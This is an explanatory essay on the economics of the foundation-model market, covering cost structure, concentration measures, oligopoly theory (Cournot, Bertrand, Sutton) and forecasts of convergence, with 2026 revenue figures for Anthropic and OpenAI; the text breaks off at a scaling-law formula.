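# The market structure of foundation-model provision: oligopoly, convergence or divergence

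## The product, the sellers and how concentration is measured

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, with many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. A provider is a company that trains such models and sells access to them, or releases them for others to run. As of December 2026, a handful of providers build the most capable models. Economists, investors and the providers themselves disagree about how the market will develop. Some expect a lasting oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, each large enough to affect the price. Others expect commoditisation, in which products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. A third group expects one provider's lead to grow because its models help to build their own successors.

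These camps often address different questions, because the number of sellers is separate from how much their products differ. Products can be nearly identical even when only three firms can afford to make them. Separating the two requires knowing what a provider pays for, who the providers are, and what it means to call a market concentrated.

### Fixed and marginal cost

A provider first trains a model by running a huge computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until the model performs well. It pays for the chips, electricity, data, researchers and failed experiments before it has any customers. This is a fixed cost because it stays the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. It is also largely a sunk cost, since the provider can't recover the money if the model disappoints.

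The provider then runs the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. Each request uses chip time, so inference has a marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. Providers measure usage in tokens, the small fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Businesses usually pay per million tokens, and consumers by the month. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, earns most of its revenue from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

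If a provider spends F on training and c on each unit of inference, and sells Q units, its average cost per unit is F/Q + c. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs $1. A provider that sells 500 million of these million-token units has an average cost of $3 per unit. One that sells 5 billion has an average cost of $1.20. At a price of $1.50, both earn 50 cents per unit over marginal cost, but the larger firm makes a profit and the smaller one loses money. At a price of $1, neither recovers any of its training costs, however much it sells.

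In real accounts the two costs are harder to separate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found in the company's prospectus for its public share sale that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about twice its computing costs of $5.6 billion. But Tully also found $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. A provider pays for a reserved data centre whether or not requests fill it. While reserved chips are idle, one more request costs almost nothing. Once they are full, the provider has to buy capacity at short notice, and Anthropic states in its filing that this costs "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company attributed its $567 million operating loss that quarter mainly to this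 short-term compute. Marginal cost therefore jumps when reserved capacity runs out, and the size of the jump depends on how well the provider predicted demand a year or more ahead.

Market power can be judged by the margin between price and cost. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, considers this approach technically more correct than looking at market shares but hard to apply to digital products, because their marginal costs are low or zero and there is no workable way to include the fixed cost of developing a product that is continually developed. The first difficulty is milder for foundation models, because providers spend billions of dollars on inference. The second is worse, because a provider is always training the next model while it sells the current one, so it can earn a healthy margin on inference while the company as a whole loses money.

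### The firms in December 2026

Among the companies that do little besides build and sell models, Anthropic has the largest revenue. Nolan reports that it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It sells mainly to businesses, and Tully counted 11,900 that each pay it more than $100,000 a year. Its shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

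OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). OpenAI, which is still private, is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

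Google, the maker of Gemini, also designs its own AI chips, owns a cloud business and can offer its models through search and smartphones. Its revenue from models is harder to measure. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, points out that Google bundles much of its business AI into its office software and cloud services, so the sales don't appear as spending on models. Any revenue ranking that leaves Google out, or guesses at its sales, therefore lacks reliable figures for a major seller.

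The sellers also include Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of these models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. Revenue understates how much these firms' models are used, because another company can host the models and keep what customers pay.

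Four more companies train large models but sell less of them. Meta makes Llama, and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, makes Grok. Amazon trains its own models, but its bigger role is selling computing power and other companies' models. Mistral, in Paris, releases the weights of many of its models. Pejic writes that Llama and Grok "lack clout in the market", while Hovenkamp cites Grok, along with DeepSeek, as a sign of how vulnerable a dominant position can be. Both can be right, because a newcomer can build a strong model quickly and still fail to find many buyers for it.

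Even the two firm numbers in this list, $17 billion and $10 billion, are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share in some partner channels, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 explained in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the first method records $100 in revenue and the second records $80. Annualised revenue, which scales up a recent short period to a full year, is even less exact. OpenAI's annualised figure at the end of September was about $50 billion, although four quarters like the one just finished would total $40 billion. Landymore notes that the $50 billion was $20 billion below what the company had told investors a month earlier.

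### The effective number of firms

A simple count of sellers treats a giant and a start-up as equals. Economists correct for this with the effective number of firms, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares of those shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. One divided by 0.30 is about 3.3, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 firms of equal size. The result would be exactly 4 if each firm held 25 percent, and about 1.4 if one held 85 percent and the others 5 percent each. The sum of the squared shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to help decide which mergers to examine more closely.

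The formula is easy to apply but very sensitive to its inputs. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the whole market, their third-quarter revenues would give them shares of 63 and 37 percent, and the effective number of firms would be 1.9. Google's figure is missing, but if we assume purely for illustration that it sold as much as OpenAI, the number rises to 2.8.

For the narrower market of business spending on access to language models through programming interfaces, Pejic cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55 percent, close to double OpenAI's share. The square of 55 percent is 0.30, so the effective number of sellers cannot exceed 3.3, however many sellers divide the rest. With OpenAI at about 28 percent, it must lie between 2.4 and 2.6. This range is less certain than it looks, because Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and its estimate omits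 the sales that Google bundles with other products.

### Why the shares do not agree

In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026), a competition lawyer at the University of Tübingen, examines how useful market shares are and considers four ways to measure them: turnover, token volume, model downloads and web traffic. People use models in so many ways that it is difficult to find data that cover the whole market and can be added together.

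Several measures of market share are incomplete. Revenue excludes companies that run free models on their own machines. Download counts don't measure use, because a single download may serve a million people or none. Web traffic includes visits to a chatbot's site but not software that calls a model directly. Consumer subscriptions cover only a small share of the public. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 2.9 percent of US consumers were paying for a major service in April 2026.

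A provider's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending, because token prices vary enormously. Tokens still look like the most natural unit, since they are what a provider produces. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of the tokens in one week of mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to models from many companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer and colleagues, 2025), using earlier data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud, found open models 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. If, as a crude assumption, this discount applied to every token, then out of every 100 tokens the 69.1 open ones would bring in as much as 6.9 closed ones, against 30.9 for the closed models themselves. Open models would then have 18 percent of spending,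 making them a fringe rather than the dominant sellers. OpenRouter's customers are also hardly typical buyers, since they have chosen a service built for switching between models.

It is also unclear which company the tokens should be credited to. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March. (The Fireworks figure is from the summer, so the comparison somewhat overstates its lead.) One could credit that volume to Fireworks, which sells the inference, or to the developers who trained the models and may see little of the money. Thomas discusses this distinction between downloading a model and buying inference as a service before turning to market shares.

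Thomas concludes that the usual order of a competition case doesn't work when nobody can measure market shares properly. Lawyers ordinarily define the market, then calculate shares, then assess market power. For AI models, these three steps become a single inquiry into what constrains each seller, and Thomas wants more evidence for it, especially from customer surveys.

One can also count firms by what they can offer instead of what they sell. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", the best performance a buyer can get at each price. Over three years the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8, and a place there tended to last only a few months. The OECD still describes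 the market as "highly oligopolistic" because entry is so expensive. One can therefore defend a count of 47 if it covers all firms that build models, 8 if it covers those that offer the best deal at some price, or about 2.5 if it covers those that businesses mostly pay.

Rapid turnover also makes concentration hard to measure. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, observe that products in digital markets change every few months, so a firm's share today may be a poor guide to its share next year. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes replacing the single concentration figure with a dashboard of several indices. They measure market power, how easily newcomers enter and grow, how much firms innovate, how often their market rankings change, how readily customers switch, and who can get the key inputs. This is sensible, but Aoki lets the weights vary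 between technologies and over time, so two analysts who weight innovation and access to inputs differently could disagree, from the same dashboard, about whether the market is healthy.

Because these measures are so loose, informed observers can name different leaders within four months. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, referred in passing to "the OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", which described who was selling at the time. On December 4 Pejic, writing in Fortune, described a two-horse race between Anthropic and Google, although by Pejic's own account OpenAI's revenue was growing about as fast as Anthropic's and ChatGPT still led among consumers. Pejic was predicting which companies can keep paying for better models, given OpenAI's losses, Anthropic's new access to public investors and Google's other businesses.

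### Capability gap and time lag

Two separate measures, the capability gap and the time lag, describe how far apart models are in ability. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two models at the same date, in points on a stated scale. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date, and the time lag is how long ago the frontier reached a trailing model's current level. If the best model scores 150, a rival's best scores 143 and the frontier reached 143 six months ago, the gap is 7 points and the lag is six months.

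When the frontier moves at a steady pace, the gap between the leader and a rival equals that pace multiplied by the rival's lag. Here, 14 points a year times half a year gives a gap of 7 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year and the rival stays six months behind, the gap grows to 14 points. The leader then appears to be pulling away when measured by the gap, even though the lag is the same. Much of the disagreement over convergence and divergence comes from which of the two measures a writer has plotted.

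The choice of scale and starting point also matters. Gaps shrink on a test that most models nearly ace because the top scores can't rise much further, so Cloutier and colleagues use different tests for different periods. They report that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a period has halved with each new period. But the leader has usually released something better by the time a follower reaches that fixed target, so a shorter catch-up time does not by itself mean a smaller gap to the current frontier.

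### Three outcomes and two questions

With these measures, the three forecasts become claims that evidence could count against.

| Outcome | Number of firms | Capability gap | Margin over marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting oligopoly | A few, and largely the same few for years | Modest among the few, wide between them and everyone else | High enough, for long enough, to pay for the next model |
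| Convergence | Many or few | Shrinks until most buyers stop noticing it | Falls towards zero if buyers then choose on price |
| Divergence | Effective number falls towards one | Widens with each generation | High for the leader, thin for the rest |

Unlike oligopoly and divergence, convergence leaves the number of firms open. Gahntz (2026), a policy researcher writing mainly for European governments, explains why in *Who Wins AI?* with a grid of four scenarios. The scenarios depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

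If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, the result is "Generic AI", in which many companies catch up with the frontier and models come to resemble medicines whose patents have run out. If models are interchangeable but expensive to build, the result is "Brent Crude AI", named after the grade of oil, in which only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to build them. Capabilities have converged in both scenarios, but the first has many sellers and the second has few. We therefore can't infer from a falling capability gap that the number of sellers will rise, or from a short list of sellers that their products differ.

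In the other two scenarios, some models remain distinct. In "Specialized Frontiers", models are cheap to build and general-purpose ones are largely interchangeable, but companies keep lasting leads in fields where they hold data that others lack. In "Big AI", each generation needs more computing power, data and capital than the last, and a few giants collect oligopoly profits. Gahntz argues that only "Big AI" would justify the assumptions behind the leading labs' valuations. If so, investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion are forecasting both that models will stay distinct and that building them will take ever more resources.

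The grid does not distinguish between a stable group of three very large firms and a single leader that keeps pulling further ahead. Both would fall in the Big AI corner, since in each case models differ and capital is scarce, but they would be very different markets for customers and governments. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether leading in one generation of models makes it easier to lead in the next.

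## The case for a lasting oligopoly

Those who expect a lasting oligopoly argue mainly from costs. A provider has to spend so much before its first sale that few companies will enter the market, but customers may spend enough to keep more than one in business. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why the costs favour large providers. Older work on market entry explains why the result need not be a single firm.

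### Why costs favour a few providers

Korinek and Vipra start from economies of scale, which lower a provider's average cost as it spreads its training bill over more customers. Providers also pay for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular use. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and the customer often already owns the data. A healthcare company, for example, can fine-tune a model on its own treatment records.

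Because adapting a model is cheap, foundation models also have economies of scope, the savings a firm makes by serving several uses together. One model can edit text, plan a holiday, find errors in computer code and give health advice. A company that trained a model from scratch only for programmers would have to recover the whole cost from them, while a general provider could spread it across all its customers. The specialist can avoid this disadvantage by starting from someone else's open-weight model, but then it depends on others to keep releasing good ones.

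Newcomers must also compete for scarce inputs. Researchers have found scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power, or compute. These laws make large purchases of compute less risky, and Korinek and Vipra expected compute to remain a bottleneck. They also expected high-quality public text to run short, and cite a finding that 79 percent of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect web pages. Companies that own search engines, video sites or social networks have private supplies of data. Others can train on text that models generate, but producing it takes more compute.

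Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and other skilled researchers, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from a leading company. These researchers find ways to train models with less compute. An early leader's chips therefore help it both to train models and to recruit the people who make training cheaper.

Korinek and Vipra then ask whether the market could tip, meaning that one company turns an early lead into dominance that rivals can't reverse. Many digital platform markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Four forces drove this: economies of scale and scope, network effects, user data, and users' reluctance to switch.

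Foundation models share some of these forces. Their economies of scale and scope are just as large, and users are slow to switch providers. Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people join, are much weaker, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. Conversations with users provide training data, but they are not the main source of better models. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour a follower if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. They add that using models to build better models, a force that platforms lacked, would favour a single leader over a stable group.

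Vipra and Korinek's forecasts show how hard it is to weigh these forces. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead, their *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier and intense competition behind it. By November 2024 they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4, and described competition as fierce. This is good evidence against a rapid move to monopoly. It is weaker evidence against oligopoly, because the labs had surpassed a 20-month-old model, and far fewer were competing for first place.

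### Why natural monopoly need not mean one seller

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. If four providers each spend $25 billion to train equally good models, they spend $100 billion on something one of them could have supplied for $25 billion. Vipra and Korinek say in a footnote that a single producer would avoid this duplication but gain substantial market power.

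By this test, any product with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost is a natural monopoly, however many firms sell it. The test identifies the cheapest arrangement, but markets often end up with a more expensive one. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019), a survey of economic theory, instead uses a test based on profit. A market has room for only one firm if a second firm's entry would lower the price so much that the entrant could not recover its fixed cost. Several firms can survive as long as the gap between price and marginal cost is large enough to cover the cost of each firm training its own model.

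### How many firms a market can pay for

The simplest way to count those firms is with a model of competition that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. For providers, quantity can mean the amount of inference they prepare to sell.

Suppose that customers spend a fixed total S each year, so that they buy twice as much if the price halves. Every firm has the same marginal cost c and pays F a year for training. If one firm sells q units and the whole industry sells Q, the price is S/Q, and the firm's profit before fixed costs is:

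q × S/Q − c × q

Selling more gives the firm a larger share but lowers the price of everything it sells. It therefore expands until the revenue from one more unit, S(Q − q)/Q², has fallen to c. If all n firms do the same, then Q = nq, and it follows that:

- price = c × n/(n − 1)
- each firm's profit before fixed costs = S/n²

Each firm takes in S/n and keeps 1/n of that after paying for inference, which leaves it S/n². A new rival reduces this profit both by taking customers and by lowering the price. Firms enter as long as S/n² is at least F, so entry stops at n = √(S/F), rounded down to a whole number. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives the same formula.

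Suppose, for illustration, that customers spend $400 billion a year and that staying at the frontier costs each firm $25 billion a year. The square root of 400/25 is 4, so the market supports four firms. Each takes in $100 billion, spends $75 billion on inference and has $25 billion left, exactly enough for training. The price is one third above marginal cost. A fifth firm would cut each firm's profit before fixed costs to $16 billion, so all five would lose money.

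| Customers' spending, S | Fixed cost per firm, F | Number of firms | Price ÷ marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $25 billion | 4 | 1.33 |
| $1,600 billion | $25 billion | 8 | 1.14 |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | 2 | 2.00 |
| $1,600 billion | $100 billion | 4 | 1.33 |

The number of firms doubles if spending quadruples and training costs stay the same, and halves if training costs quadruple and spending stays the same. If both quadruple, there are still four firms, in a market four times as large. Korinek and Vipra describe the same two effects. Rising investment reduces the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. They found it unclear whether investment or market size would grow faster.

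The formula also shows how profits can last without attracting newcomers. If training costs $30 billion instead of $25 billion, the market can support only three firms. Each earns $44 billion before training costs and $14 billion after them. A fourth firm would earn only $25 billion before training costs, so it would lose $5 billion.

An additional firm can make society worse off. Polo explains that when products are identical and fixed costs are large, free entry tends to bring in too many firms, because a newcomer counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain. In the first row of the table, the fourth firm lowers the price from 1.5 to 1.33 times marginal cost. This raises the combined gains of buyers and sellers by about $14 billion a year, but the extra training costs $25 billion. If the products differ, the newcomer also adds variety, and economists can't tell from theory alone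 whether there are too many firms or too few.

Real providers are not equal. Polo also describes markets in which a few strong firms compete with a fringe of weaker ones that only just break even. If a strong firm cuts its costs, perhaps by designing its own chips, it expands, and fringe firms leave until the price returns to its original level, so the strong firm keeps the savings.

### Why a growing market may not add firms

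For the last row of the table, we assumed that training costs rise with the market. The economist John Sutton gave a reason to expect this in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Sutton distinguished exogenous sunk costs, which technology sets, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, from endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising or research, which firms choose in order to make their product more attractive than their rivals'.

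A larger market has room for more firms if costs are exogenous. If costs are endogenous, a larger market also makes having the best product more valuable, so existing firms raise their spending and the market's growth doesn't make room for newcomers. Training fits the endogenous case well. A provider that spends $25 billion a year on training does so because customers will leave if a rival's model is clearly better, not because the technology requires that much spending.

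Polo presents a small version of the theory that makes the limit explicit. Prices are fixed, and M is the total that all firms together earn above marginal cost. Each firm chooses how much to spend on attracting customers, and its market share depends on its spending raised to a power γ. If γ is 1, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets twice as many customers. If γ is 2, it gets four times as many. When every firm has chosen its best level of spending, n firms together spend this fraction of M:

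γ × (n − 1)/n

Firms can't keep spending more than they earn, so this fraction cannot stay above 1. If γ is greater than 1, the number of firms can't exceed γ/(γ − 1). With γ at 1.5 the limit is three firms, and with γ at 1.25 it is five. The limit does not depend on the size of the market. If M is $100 billion and γ is 1.5, three firms spend $33 billion each and break even. If M grows to $400 billion, they spend $133 billion each and again only break even, so there is still no room for a fourth firm.

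If γ is 1 or less, there is no such limit, and a growing market keeps adding firms. The argument for oligopoly therefore depends on how strongly customers follow spending. That depends on how much a model improves when its provider spends more on it, and on how many customers a slightly better model attracts. The first effect may be small at the frontier while the second is large, so evidence of diminishing returns to training doesn't by itself rule out a lasting oligopoly.

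Customers may still gain from this kind of concentration. Ford and Stern worked through an example based on Sutton's equations, in which firms begin to compete on quality once the market passes a certain size. Their formulas imply that, however much the market grows beyond that size, the number of firms falls only from about 3.1 to 2.6, while the price rises from about 1.5 to 1.6 times marginal cost. Quality rises much faster than price, so customers get more for each dollar. This conclusion assumes that customers care only about the ratio of quality to price, and a customer who needs nothing better than last year's model gains much less.

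*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) shows when price competition between products of different quality limits the number of firms that can coexist. According to Polo, this happens when better quality mainly raises fixed costs, not marginal costs. The best firms can then charge so little that nobody wants a worse product, even at a low price. Foundation models meet this condition only in part, because a stronger model may also cost more to run. Open-weight models handle a large share of tokens on OpenRouter, which suggests that many customers still choose a cheaper, weaker model when it is good enough for the job.

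### The comparison with cloud computing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the Cournot model to the industry in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on February 13, 2026. He expects AI to have as many large providers as cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four", rather than a monopoly. He said that companies like Facebook became monopolies through network effects, whereas high costs of entry produce industries with a few firms.

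Running a cloud business takes a great deal of capital and many skills that are hard to acquire. An investor who puts $100 billion into a new one is also betting that the newcomer can do everything the established companies do. Even if it can, its arrival lowers everyone's profits, including its own. Amodei added that cloud services are very similar and still earn reasonable margins. Models differ in style and strengths, so he argued that their margins should hold up at least as well.

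Amodei illustrated how profits could arise with an imaginary provider that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half for training and half for inference, and earns $150 billion from the inference, for a profit of $50 billion. Compute has to be ordered in advance, so if demand is lower than expected, the provider has spare chips for research but loses money. If demand is higher, it makes more profit but has less compute for research. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned its spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies because of this risk, since even a slight miscalculation could ruin it.

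The margins in this example are much higher than the simple Cournot formula gives. Revenue is three times the cost of inference, whereas under the formula three identical firms would charge 1.5 times marginal cost and four would charge 1.33 times. For three firms to charge three times marginal cost, total demand would have to be half as sensitive to price as the formula assumes, or the firms' models would have to differ considerably. Amodei meant his figures only to illustrate the logic, but they show that having few sellers is not enough to produce such margins.

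Patel pointed out that the three leading companies were losing money, which Amodei attributed to the cost of training the next model. A model might cost $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and earn $4 billion, but in the same year the company might spend $10 billion training the next model. Amodei expects this growth in training costs to level off eventually, because the industry's compute was tripling every year and the economy can't grow nearly that fast.

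Patel objected that a provider which stopped training would earn profits for about two months and then lose its margins, since it would no longer have the best model. On this view, training is a running cost of staying in business, and the profit on an individual model means little. Patel also argued that a provider can charge only for its model's advantage over the best alternative, so it would have to stay ahead forever. This holds if providers compete by cutting prices, but not in the Cournot model, where firms with identical products all earn a margin because each limits its output.

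The comparison with cloud computing has other weaknesses. A company that has stored its data and built its software on one cloud service may find it expensive to leave. Customers can also become tied to a model provider, but perhaps less tightly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counted three major providers of inference to large businesses in April 2026, the number Amodei would expect, and described many customers as dependent on one of them. It also noted that businesses increasingly use software that can send a request to any of several models, which may make switching cheaper. Amodei also runs one of the three companies, and its investors have good reason to hope the comparison is right.

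Amodei offered one counter-argument. If AI models learn to build new models by themselves, the ability to make them could spread throughout the economy. But in that case, he said, the same would happen to every other industry, and no company would have much protection from competition. Patel thought AI might be affected sooner, because AI research depends especially heavily on intelligence and its methods already spread unusually fast.

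### What if providers compete on price?

The main objection to the oligopoly case comes from another classic model, Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose two providers sell identical models and each has enough chips to serve everyone. If one charges $1.50 per million tokens, the other can take the whole market by charging $1.49. The first then cuts its price to $1.48, and so on, so two firms are enough to push the price down to marginal cost.

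At that price, as in the earlier example of fixed and marginal costs, no volume of sales pays for training. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, assumes that a provider trains a model only if the margin it expects to earn over the model's life, discounted to today's value, at least equals the cost of training. With the earlier example's $1 billion training cost and 50-cent margin, the provider has to sell 2 billion units, before any discounting. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly concludes that, unless something keeps customers from switching, competing providers cut prices until they earn nothing from serving them, and then leave the market.

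The 2024 market roughly fit this objection. Korinek and Vipra reported that many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their variable costs, and judged the market to be close to Bertrand competition.

However, a company that foresees a price war will not pay to train a second identical model, so the likely result is a single seller rather than many. Polo likewise finds, across many models of competition, that the more fiercely firms compete on price, the fewer of them a market can support. In Shaked and Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982), two firms can earn profits by offering different levels of quality. If a third enters, at least two of the three choose the highest quality, and the price war between them wipes out everyone's profits.

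The threat of entry would restrain the one remaining seller only weakly. According to the theory of contestable markets, a monopolist won't charge more than its average cost if a newcomer can enter, undercut it, and leave with its investment intact. A provider that leaves can rent out its chips or use them for something else, but it can't get back what it spent on training a model that nobody buys. Korinek and Vipra regard the frontier as contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, and point out that xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. But a monopolist can cut its prices in a day, long before a newcomer has finished training.

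One reply to the objection is that providers have limited capacity. The provider that charges $1.49 can't take the whole market if its chips are busy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* includes the case in which a rival's capacity is full and its cost of serving one more client rises sharply, so customers stay with their current provider. Economists have shown that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with the same result as in the Cournot model, provided that capacity is expensive enough. Providers commit to data centres long before they know the demand, so Cournot's assumption that firms choose quantities is fairly realistic here. But the protection lasts only while chips are scarce, since a provider with idle chips has a strong incentive to cut its prices.

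Providers might also avoid a price war because they expect to keep competing with each other. A firm that undercuts its rivals gains customers for a short time, then loses later profits because its rivals cut their prices too. Polo shows that n identical firms can keep the price at the monopoly level without an explicit agreement if a dollar of profit in the next period is worth at least (n − 1)/n dollars to them today. Up to five firms can do this if that dollar is worth 80 cents today, but only two can if it is worth 50 cents. A provider that expects a rival's model to overtake its own within months will put a low value on future profits, so this restraint is probably fragile. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek knew of no examples of collusion among providers.

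The more durable reply is that the products differ. In one standard model that Polo presents, each customer has personal preferences among the products, and the price is:

price = c + n/(γ × (n − 1))

Here γ measures how readily customers switch to save money. If marginal cost is $1 per million tokens and γ is 2, three firms charge $1.75. Even with an unlimited number of firms, the price falls only to $1.50, because each firm has some customers who prefer its product. If γ doubles to 4, the three firms charge $1.38, and as γ rises further, the price approaches marginal cost. A few providers can therefore keep earning enough to train new models if customers still care about the differences between them, even when no provider is clearly ahead.

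## The case for convergence in capability

People who forecast convergence expect every serious provider to end up with a model of similar ability and then compete on cost. The best-known early versions of this forecast came from a Google engineer and a venture capitalist. Researchers at MIT later gave it a mathematical basis and then identified its limits.

### The "no moat" memo

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI", as Fortune (2023) reported. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's phrase, is an advantage that protects a business from its competitors. The text leaked within weeks, and SemiAnalysis published it in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

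Sernau's evidence came mostly from the previous month. In early March someone had leaked the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model. Outsiders soon ran it on a laptop and trained it to follow instructions. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a correction that can be thousands of times smaller. An update cost about $100. One team spent $300 training the chatbot Vicuna, partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Researchers at Berkeley asked people to compare their open model, Koala, with ChatGPT. More than half the time, people preferred Koala or had no preference.

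Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that giant models were slowing it down, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Patel and Ahmad published the memo but disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed with it, according to TechYes.

The memo's evidence was narrower than its conclusion. Most of the cheap projects started from a model that Meta had paid to train, so they showed only that adapting a good existing model is cheap. Sernau himself called the method behind Vicuna's favourable results suspect, because it used GPT-4 as the judge. The memo's prediction about customers has also done badly. Anthropic's weights are not free to download, yet customers paid the company $17 billion in one quarter of 2026. Either the free models were not good enough for those customers, or the customers were paying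 for something besides quality.

### Palihapitiya's forecast

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, forecast that models would become "asymptotically similar", meaning ever more alike but not necessarily identical. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks forecasts from the show, dates the remark to about a year and a half before November 2025, or around spring 2024. Palihapitiya compared foundation models with ride-hailing and thought that "one startup can probably win", alongside many open-source alternatives, and that the contest would become "an arms race on cost and compute".

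The original forecast was that models would have similar ability but that the market for closed models would be very concentrated, with a single winner. People who quote only the forecast's two famous words leave out the single winner. According to All-In Predictions, the forecaster also said that refining training data would push costs beyond the reach of all but a few companies. This is close to Gahntz's "Brent Crude AI", in which models are interchangeable but few can afford to build them.

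Palihapitiya has often repeated his claim that the models are similar. According to All-In Predictions, he said in June 2024 that every model was "roughly the same" and expected customers to pay mainly for "scaffolding", the tools and software around the models. However, he has changed the number of winners he expects. In June 2026 he described three winning "pillars" to Axios (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, and an American champion of open models, a position he thought Meta had failed to take.

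His economic forecast has been less accurate so far. In February 2024 he said that open source would drive the economic value of models to zero, but All-In Predictions notes that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $10 billion by mid-2025.

By July 2026 Chamath Palihapitiya was comparing model prices by the "barrel of intelligence", roughly a million tokens. Webull's *Chamath Palihapitiya Says Meta and Elon Musk Could End the '$50 Barrel ...'* reports his prices per barrel as $56 from Anthropic, $26 from OpenAI, $1 from Google or xAI, and 50 cents from Chinese developers. He judged the cheaper models "80 to 95% as good" and concluded that the prices of the expensive ones would have to fall.

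The same prices can also suggest that the models are not interchangeable. If customers saw them as interchangeable, hardly anyone would pay 56 times as much for one of them. Some buyers evidently value the last 5 to 20 percent very highly, and Palihapitiya accepts that complex work such as cybersecurity still needs the premium models. The forecast is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that this last part will shrink or stop mattering.

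### Why a compute advantage buys less over time

Scaling laws supply one. In them, researchers usually measure a model's error as loss. Each time a model predicts the next token of a text, it gets a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If it was certain of the right token, the penalty is zero. If it gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69. The average penalty falls with training compute C roughly as follows:

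L = E + a × C^(−α)

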